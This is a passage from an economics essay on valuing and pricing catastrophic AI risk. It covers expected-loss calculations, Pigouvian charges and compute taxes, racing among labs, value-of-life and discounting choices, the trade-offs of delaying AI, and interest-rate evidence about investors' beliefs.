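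The baseline may well understate how much spending can reduce risk. It assumes that roughly $30 trillion would remove only a quarter of the total risk. Its estimate of the value of the first billion dollars depends on that assumption, although the first billion could pay for unusually cheap and useful precautions. The case for modest spending is therefore stronger than the corrected baseline suggests, but it needs evidence about particular precautions.

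### Three amounts that people confuse

The total expected loss, the best amount to spend on prevention and the charge that would make a developer take proper care are three different amounts. A government therefore could not use Jones's model to work out what to charge OpenAI, even if the model were correct.

The expected loss is the easiest to calculate. The United States has about 340 million people, and at $10 million each their lives come to $3.4 quadrillion, or $3,400 trillion. Muller's estimate of the pollution damage from all American data centers was $24.6 billion in 2025. A catastrophe that killed every American would have the same expected cost if its yearly chance were only

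> $24.6 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion ≈ 1 in 138,000

A 1 percent risk over a decade is about a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, which would give an expected loss of $3.4 trillion a year, 138 times the pollution damage. This estimate assumes, without establishing, that a value based on small risks to individuals can be applied to the death of everybody. Applying it that way puts the total loss at about 110 years of US output.

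To compare the three amounts, suppose that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 and that each $10 billion of safety work halves the remaining risk. American companies spend $670 billion a year on computing, and a 1 percent increase in that spending would add 1 in 10 million to the yearly chance.

| Amount | How to calculate it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected loss | Yearly chance × value of the lives | $340 billion a year |
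| Best spending on prevention | Spend until one more dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss | About $46 billion a year |
| Corrective charge | Expected loss from one more unit of activity | 5 cents per dollar of computing |

The charge has to depend on the extra risk because a developer can change only what it does next. Dividing the $340 billion by all the computing would give a charge of 51 cents per dollar of computing. That is ten times too high in this example, because most of the danger would exist without the last 1 percent of computing. An average charge could also be too low if the extra computing added far more risk than average, for example by producing the first model able to design a deadly virus. At an added risk of 1 in 100,000, the charge would be $5 per dollar of computing, which would shut down most of the industry.

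Nobody has measured how much one more training run would add to the risk of an AI catastrophe. Surveys don't help much, because they collect estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, not of how much each run adds. The 5-cent charge would raise about $34 billion a year, and there is no reason to expect this to match the $46 billion that is worth spending on prevention.

### Why rivalry makes the charge hard to assign

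Suppose three developers are all close to building a dangerous model, and the chance of catastrophe is 3 percent. If one of them stopped, the other two would get there slightly later, and the chance would drop to 2.9 percent. By that test, each developer adds 0.1 percentage points, so charges based on these amounts would cover only 0.3 points, a tenth of the risk. The same kind of test could attribute all of PJM's price increase to each of two causes, but here it leaves most of the risk unattributed.

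Charging each developer for a third of the risk would cover the total, but it would overstate how much risk any one of them could prevent by stopping alone. A developer's effect on the risk also depends on how the others react. If its progress makes its rivals hurry, it adds more than 0.1 points. If it is unusually careful and a reckless company would take its place if it stopped, it could even reduce the risk.

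Jones calls the race among AI labs a prisoner's dilemma in an interview with Gilson (2026). Each lab reasons that the race will continue without it and that it may be safer than the others, so it keeps racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how much racing speeds up development. In its illustrative model, three racing labs get through the period of rapid AI takeoff in 18 months, but they would take 69 months under a common rule on how much they devote to research.

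The labs in that model go too fast for two reasons: each wants to win the market, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, competition for the market accounts for 44 percent of the extra risk from racing, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the causes. Removing the competition first would eliminate 69 percent of the extra risk. These figures imply that a charge making every lab bear all the danger it adds would eliminate about 81 percent, even if the competition continued. This would require somebody to be able to calculate the charge.

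*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives less reason to rely on the labs' own fear of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would ruin every lab no matter which one caused it, each lab faces the same loss whether it deploys now or waits, so the loss doesn't affect its decision. Making the catastrophe worse then would not slow the race. A tax paid only by the lab that goes ahead would affect the decision, which is a good argument for having one.

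### A case for spending that ignores future generations

Governments can pay for prevention without determining which developer caused the risk. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley evaluate a package of precautions against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, using the cost-benefit test that US agencies use for road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

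Shulman and Thornley expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. If at least five-ninths of Americans would die in the catastrophe, the package saves an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it at 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 percent of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits exceed the cost even if future generations are given no weight.

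These choices are cautious, except for the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by claiming that if we imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their best guess is five times higher.

Most of the money would go to biosecurity, though, and only up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance. The AI spending could be wasteful even if the whole package were worthwhile. On their assumptions, the AI spending would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, or 1 in 52,000 counting only Americans alive today. This test is much easier to pass than Jones's because $10 billion only has to be worth spending, not be the best total. The test also doesn't establish who should pay.

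### Slowing adoption

Prevention can also mean waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might turn out to be disastrous. In their example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. When it arrives, half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming, to about 8 percent after 20 years. It is therefore better to start with the least dangerous uses and expand later.

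On the best path, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and the old one at 2 percent. It takes almost 60 years if the new one grows at 3.8 percent. Faster growth delays adoption because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows along with the technology's abilities, so being stuck with it does more harm. Without that assumption, a better technology is normally worth adopting sooner.

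Companies adopt too fast when they ignore some of the damage, and a tax on using the technology can correct this:

> yearly tax = yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × yearly damage the company ignores ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

In the example, the yearly chance of disaster starts at 1 percent, the damage would be four times a sector's output, and the company would bear half of the damage. With a discount rate of 4 percent and growth of 2.6 percent, the tax is 71 percent of the sector's output. If growth is 3.8 percent instead, the tax is five times the output.

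The right tax differs by use. A single rate delays adoption by every company, but it can't stop a sector from adopting early if the damage falls mostly on other people. Acemoglu and Lensman show that temporarily banning the most dangerous uses can be better than no regulation.

Their model fits fraud and cyberattacks better than the loss of control over a new AI system. They assume that the number of companies using the technology doesn't affect when the disaster arrives, so slow adoption limits the damage without making the disaster less likely. But a dangerous system could do harm before any customer adopts it. Faster adoption can be better if it is reversible and society learns about a technology's dangers mainly by using it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) attributes this result to the economist Joshua Gans.

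Guerreiro and colleagues doubt that taxes are the right tool when developers and regulators disagree about the danger. If a regulator taxes a developer for the harm its model does, a developer who thinks the harm is a tenth as likely as the regulator does will expect to pay a tenth as much, and will release the model too readily. The regulator doesn't know how much to raise the tax to compensate, because it doesn't know what the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator instead decide whether a model needs a trial with a limited number of users, then use the results to approve or withdraw it. They compare this with Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026. A trial is less useful for a system whose worst effects can't be reversed, or one that causes harm only once it has many users.

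### What governments actually spend

One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now." Faivre and Cen report that Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research in fiscal 2026, including up to $10 million for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The $55 million is about 16 cents per American, and not all of it is for safety. The institute requested $73 million for 2027.

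Nobody appears to have published a reliable total for what AI companies and charities spend on safety. The total would be hard to define, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Lashkari similarly points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect the pace of AI development. Still, even if private spending were a hundred times the $55 million, the total would be less than 2 percent of $310 billion.

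The corrected version of Jones's model makes $310 billion a doubtful target. Shulman and Thornley's figure is lower, at up to $10 billion over a decade, but $1 billion a year is still about 18 times the $55 million.

Governments can spend around 1 percent of GDP on a long-term danger. Lashkari estimates that the United States spends 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on limiting climate change. It has spent far less on the risk of extinction from asteroids. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) calculates that the United States spent under $2 billion on planetary defense between 2015 and 2024, and roughly $300 million in 2025. Chevalier estimates that this budget makes sense only if an American life is worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of the value Jones uses.

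Part of the reason may be that deflecting an asteroid protects every country, while each government counts mainly the benefits to its own citizens. The United States and Europe pay for nearly all asteroid defense. Chevalier expects the problem to be worse for AI. Other countries could benefit from American safety research without contributing, and if the United States restricted its developers, some countries might speed up their own AI development to take their place.

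### Would a tax on computing power work?

Jones asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and spend the money on safety research. A 10 percent tax on $670 billion of computing would raise $67 billion a year if companies didn't cut back. That would pay for Shulman and Thornley's ten-year AI budget almost seven times over.

A tax on computing has practical advantages because a government can measure computing and a developer can reduce it. Faivre and Cen suggest that the amount of computing used to train frontier models could be a reasonable basis for a tax that funds oversight. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) also lists a company's computing operations as a possible basis for a Pigouvian tax, but one meant to penalize inefficiency rather than to price catastrophe.

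Computing is a poor measure of danger. The same number of chips can train a model that designs pathogens or one that makes cartoons. Better methods also keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement halves each year, the tax on building an equally dangerous model halves too.

A computing tax can even penalize safety testing. If two developers each use $1 billion of computing to train similar models, and one uses another $100 million to test its model for dangerous behavior, a 10 percent tax means that developer pays $110 million while the other pays $100 million. Exempting safety tests would fix this, but tax officials would then have to decide which tests count.

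These objections are much weaker if the purpose of the tax is to raise money. A tax that funds safety research has to be collectable and not too harmful, but it doesn't have to match the danger of each model. If the tax is meant to make developers careful, it does have to match that danger, so the rate must fall when a developer takes good precautions. Setting the rate would then require inspecting the model, and a government that does this could simply require the precautions instead.

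In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) prefer to make safety research cheaper. They propose a tax credit for it, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. The credit avoids penalizing computing, and rivals would find it easier to accept than a tax. But it is an explicit subsidy, and developers would have a strong reason to relabel ordinary product testing as safety research. A company that ignored the credit could also still impose the risk without paying for it, unless the government took back enough of its tax benefits.

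## How do valuation choices change the verdict on AI risk?

If AI has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing every American, the expected loss is $340 billion a year. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is $340 million a year. Estimates of the chance differ by more than this factor of 1,000. People also disagree about what a life is worth when everybody could die, whose lives count, and how much to discount the future. Some of these choices can reverse the verdict, while others hardly matter.

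### How likely is a catastrophe?

In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3 percent, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* Some people at the laboratories are far more pessimistic. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans in the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

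These figures cover different periods, so the table shows them as yearly chances, assuming the risk is spread evenly over each period. It also includes a February 2026 survey of 59 people who work on existential risk.

| Who | Estimate | Rough chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38 percent by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 3 percent by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 |
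| Existential-risk specialists | 25 percent by 2100, including permanent loss of human control | 1 in 260 |
| Hubinger | More than 10 percent within a decade | More than 1 in 100 |

The specialists chose a career in preventing catastrophe, so their high median is unsurprising. Medians also hide much of the disagreement. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters' estimates of the risk by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 percent at the 95th, even excluding answers of zero.

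Experts and superforecasters agree much more about smaller disasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62 percent chance and the median superforecaster 70 percent. So superforecasters think AI is likely to cause serious harm but doubt that the harm will escalate to human extinction.

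Critics say that estimates of extinction risk can't support a price, because nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions. That is a good objection to a precise tax. But a government that refuses to pick a number usually ends up charging developers nothing for the risk, which is right only if the risk is negligible.

Averaging the estimates doesn't settle the matter either, because the choice of average changes the expected loss by a factor of seven. An arithmetic average that weights 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100 equally gives about 1 in 200, nearly all of it from the higher estimate. Even with only 1 percent of the weight, the higher estimate triples the superforecasters' figure of 1 in 20,000. A geometric average, which gives the lower estimate more influence, gives about 1 in 1,400.

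Many researchers want to act without agreeing on a number. More than half of the researchers in one survey favor slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

### Does the usual value of a life still apply?

The $10 million value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks. For large risks, the amount people can pay to avoid the risk falls below that rate, and the amount they would demand to accept it rises above it. Hardly anyone could pay $10 million to avoid certain death, for example, and few people would accept certain death for $10 million. Which amount is the right price depends on whether developers need the public's permission to impose the risk, which is the old dispute between Pigou and Coase.

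At the superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 20,000, the usual rate puts the risk at $500 per American per year, which most people could pay. At 1 in 100, it comes to $100,000, which is more than US output per person. So the rate is least reliable for people who believe the highest estimates. They can still conclude that the risk is enormous, but nobody could actually collect that much money.

The verdict also depends on whether everyone dying together is worse than the same expected number of separate deaths. Over a year, a danger that kills 17,000 Americans at random has the same expected death toll as a 1-in-20,000 chance of killing all 340 million. In the first case, children grow up, other people finish the work of the dead, and the country continues. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) treats the two as equal because each person faces the same chance of dying, but notes that many people instinctively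 consider the second worse. Giving weight to that instinct would lower the tolerable risk.

### Whose lives count, and when?

The world has about 24 times as many people as the United States. If every life is worth $10 million, the world's expected loss is also about 24 times the American loss. But the IMF and many governments assign lower values to lives in poorer countries. If the value of a life is proportional to income, the world's loss is about four times the American loss, because the world's output is about four times America's.

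Counting future generations increases the estimated loss by an amount that depends on the analyst's choices. Jones's spending model includes a case with one future generation as large as the present one. It values a newborn's life twice as much as an average American adult's remaining life, so including that generation triples the loss. Including a thousand such generations, without discounting, would multiply the loss by about 2,000.

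Discounting makes little difference to a danger that could arrive soon, but a high rate gives almost no weight to distant generations. A $100 loss ten years from now counts as $82 today at a 2 percent discount rate and $51 at 7 percent. A life valued at $10 million and lost 200 years from now counts as $190,000 at 2 percent and $13 at 7 percent.

Economists discount future money because a dollar invested today grows. Many philosophers reject discounting future lives because that growth doesn't make a person matter less for being born later. Even if lives are discounted at 2 percent a year, the discount is canceled if incomes also grow by 2 percent a year and the value placed on a life grows with them.

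### Where the verdict flips

Suppose that another $10 billion a year of safety work would remove 1 percent of the risk. The spending is then worthwhile if the expected loss exceeds $1 trillion a year. The table compares the expected loss with this threshold at three probabilities. The lowest, 1 in 80 million, is the annual equivalent of the tournament's 5th-percentile forecast. The calculations use $10 million per life, and the last column triples the total, as Jones does.

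| Yearly chance of extinction | Americans alive today | Everyone alive today | Everyone alive today and one future generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 80 million | $43 million: **no** | $1 billion: **no** | $3 billion: **no** |
| 1 in 20,000 | $170 billion: **no** | $4.1 trillion: **yes** | $12 trillion: **yes** |
| 1 in 100 | $34 trillion: **yes** | $820 trillion: **yes** | $2,460 trillion: **yes** |

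At the lowest probability, the spending would fail a cost-benefit test even if it removed the whole risk. At the highest, it passes whether the test counts only Americans or everyone. At the superforecasters' estimate, it fails if the test counts only Americans but passes if it counts everyone equally. It fails again if the test values foreign lives in proportion to income, because the world's expected loss drops to about $650 billion.

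The assumption that $10 billion removes 1 percent of the risk matters just as much. If it removed 10 percent, the spending would be worthwhile at a probability of 1 in 20,000 even counting only Americans. If it removed 0.1 percent, the spending would be worthwhile at that probability only if the future generation were counted along with everyone alive today. Evidence about what safety work achieves could therefore change the result in the middle row more easily than another survey of probabilities could.

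A "no" in the table means that this particular spending would cost more than it saves. It doesn't mean that developers pay for the risk, because an expected loss can be small and still go unpaid.

### Can the expected loss be infinite?

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that rare disasters can overwhelm a cost-benefit test. Nobody knows the true odds of a climate catastrophe, and this uncertainty gives extreme outcomes more weight, which statisticians call a fat tail. The expected loss then depends on whether disasters get worse faster than they get rarer.

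Suppose a $1 trillion disaster has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, and disasters become five times rarer with each tenfold increase in size. The $1 trillion disaster adds $1 billion to the expected yearly loss, the $10 trillion one adds $2 billion, the $100 trillion one adds $4 billion, and the contributions keep doubling without end. If disasters became 20 times rarer with each tenfold increase, the contributions would halve at each step and the total would never reach $2 billion.

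Weitzman's "dismal theorem" gives conditions under which the total has no limit, which implies that society should pay any amount to reduce the risk. This can't be literally right, because by the same reasoning society should spend everything it has on each of several dangers at once. The economist William Nordhaus replies that an infinite loss requires unlimited exposure as well as a fat tail. As Bailey summarizes this criticism, Weitzman assumes that societies fear risk so much that they would spend unlimited sums to avoid it.

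If only living people count, the largest possible loss is extinction, which comes to $82 quadrillion at $10 million for each person alive today. The expected loss is then finite, but it depends largely on where losses are capped. In the example with disasters five times rarer, a cap of $10 quadrillion gives an expected loss of $31 billion a year, and a cap of $100 quadrillion gives $63 billion. Counting an endless series of future generations without discounting removes the cap and makes the expected loss infinite again.

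The theorem is less useful for pricing a risk than as a warning to check how much of an estimate comes from the single worst outcome. For AI, that outcome usually accounts for almost all of the estimate.

### The case that developers already pay

The strongest defense of the industry is that its leaders have strong reasons to be careful. They and their children would die in a catastrophe along with everybody else. Even a small disaster could ruin a company's reputation and bring lawsuits. The laboratories employ safety researchers and pay for testing. And if AI can cure diseases, any delay will cause deaths.

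The argument about shared danger is partly right, since a driver who might die in a crash drives more carefully than one who can't. But a developer bears only a small share of the loss. A developer with 5,000 employees might have 20,000 people at risk, counting families. At $10 million each, their lives are worth $200 billion. Adding $800 billion for the company itself brings their stake to $1 trillion, or 1/82,000 of the $82 quadrillion at risk worldwide. If the yearly chance of that loss is 1 in 20,000, the group's expected loss is $50 million a year and the world's is $4.1 trillion.

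The same is true of one person's decision. Suppose a founder's shares gain $50 million if the company releases a model early, and the early release adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction. At the usual value of $10 million per life, the added risk costs the founder $10,000 and everybody else $82 trillion. In Jones's model, richer people put a higher value on staying alive, so perhaps the founder's figure should be $1 billion. The risk would then cost the founder $1 million, which is still far less than the $50 million gain.

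Developers can be ignorant of the risk and also not pay for the harm they cause, and the two problems need different remedies. Some critics of the externality argument think the real problem is ignorance. They argue that a developer who understood the danger would fear it, so governments should fund research into the risk rather than tax it. Research would certainly help a developer who wrongly believes its model is safe, and a tax might not. But the founder in the example knows the risk exactly and releases the model anyway.

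Reputation and liability give developers a reason to avoid accidents they can survive. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, for example, gave every developer an incentive to check where its books came from. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, and the worst accidents would leave no customers or courts to penalize it.

Safety spending shows that developers bear some of the cost of prevention, but not that they spend enough. Some of the work also makes products easier to sell, so companies would do it even without any concern for outsiders. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude that society significantly underinvests in AI safety, even under assumptions relatively favorable to taking risks. They also say that their results are extremely sensitive to how much people dislike risk.

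### Would waiting cost more lives than it saves?

The argument from delay is the best of the four, and Jones's 2023 paper gives it a precise form. It asks what one-time chance of extinction society should accept in return for AI's benefits:

> highest acceptable risk = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI, if nobody dies)

Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate may fall by half. The verdict on AI risk depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If risk aversion is 1, doubling a person's consumption always does the same amount of good. If it is 2 or more, there is a limit to how much good consumption can do.

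| Risk aversion | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a 7.1 percent risk, because a person who already has plenty gains little from more. Longer lives, by contrast, are measured in the same units as the lives at risk, so the gain doesn't shrink as people get richer. Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent.

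Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI improves health. In the case with infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, using a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't affect health. If AI halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because all later generations would live longer too.

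But these figures compare using AI now with never using it. A society that waits a year loses one year of the benefits and keeps the rest. If AI would halve a 1 percent death rate, a year's delay results in extra deaths equal to 0.5 percent of the population, or about 41 million people worldwide. Counting deaths alone, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.5 percentage points.

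The superforecasters put the total risk at 0.38 percent, so by their estimate a year's delay would fail this test even if it removed all of the risk. If the risk is 10 percent, the delay needs to remove only a twentieth of it, or 0.5 percentage points. The threshold falls if the analyst counts years of life instead of lives, since cures would mostly save older people and extinction would also kill the young. If a cure adds 15 years on average and extinction takes away 40, the threshold drops to about 0.2 points. It falls further if future generations count, because a short delay would do them very little harm.

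Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety research is still reducing the risk. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to Jones's model. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden reported that a pause was optimal in some cases.

The 0.5 percent is also a generous estimate of AI's benefit, because no model has halved the death rate and a new drug takes years to reach patients. A government could slow the most dangerous general-purpose systems without stopping specialized medical ones. Even if developing AI quickly is right for society as a whole, developers may not be paying for the danger.

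### Do interest rates contain a warning?

Market prices can reflect a risk that is missing from developers' costs. Developers pay for the risk only if they lose money when they increase it, while market prices reflect it if investors believe in it and trade accordingly. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, look for evidence of this belief in real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation.

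They argue that people who expect to be much richer save less, because they won't need the money, and people who expect to be dead save less because they can't use it. Either way, lenders become scarce and real rates rise. In the simplest version,

> real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + growth rate of consumption

With impatience at 1 percent and economic growth at 1 percent a year, the discount rate is 2 percent. If AI raised growth to 30 percent, the discount rate would be 31 percent. A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction would add about one percentage point to the rate.

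Chow and colleagues first made the argument when long-term real interest rates were low. They inferred from the low rates that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. The question is still open. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations haven't yet appeared in interest rates.

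Reasonable evidence links real interest rates to expected growth. Chow and colleagues find, in data from dozens of countries, that real rates are higher where forecasters expect faster growth. The link with extinction risk is harder to test, and few people seem to spend their savings because they fear extinction.

Even the growth argument has exceptions. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth takes different forms. If AI invents products that people badly want, they may save more to buy them. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep extra money valuable. They also note that uncertainty about future income can lower interest rates, because anxious people save.

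Bond yields have moved in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 dates when forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their predictions for the arrival of general AI. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

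In a simple model, a fall of this size means that each release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. The second figure adds up to 2.9 points over 30 releases, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi also compare ordinary bonds with inflation-linked ones and reject the claim that changes in this chance explain the whole fall.

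They discuss several other explanations. The gains from AI may go to rich people who save most of them, or they may go to shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds fear for their wages. Kung, Lustig and Paron's *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, in The Two Cents, questions whether investors are lowering their growth forecasts. The three have suggested that good AI news makes government debt safer by improving the budget outlook. The price of insuring that debt against default gives this little support, since it mostly didn't move around the releases. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) adds the puzzle that yields fall after developers release closed models but rise after they release open ones, which anyone can download.

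Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, report that many estimates of the long-run real rate in the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction would add roughly the same amount. But their own estimates of the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI releases, so AI news doesn't explain the increase.

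Most of the disputed risk estimates are also too small to detect in interest rates. The superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 20,000 would add 0.005 percentage points, which would be lost in daily fluctuations. Rates can be evidence against the view that investors expect a large risk soon, but not evidence of whether they expect a small risk or none.

If investors did come to believe in a 1 percent yearly risk and real interest rates rose by a point, a developer with $100 billion of debt would eventually pay another $1 billion a year in interest. Other borrowers, such as bakeries and families with mortgages, would pay the extra point too, and the developer's rate would be the same whether it made its own models safer or more dangerous.
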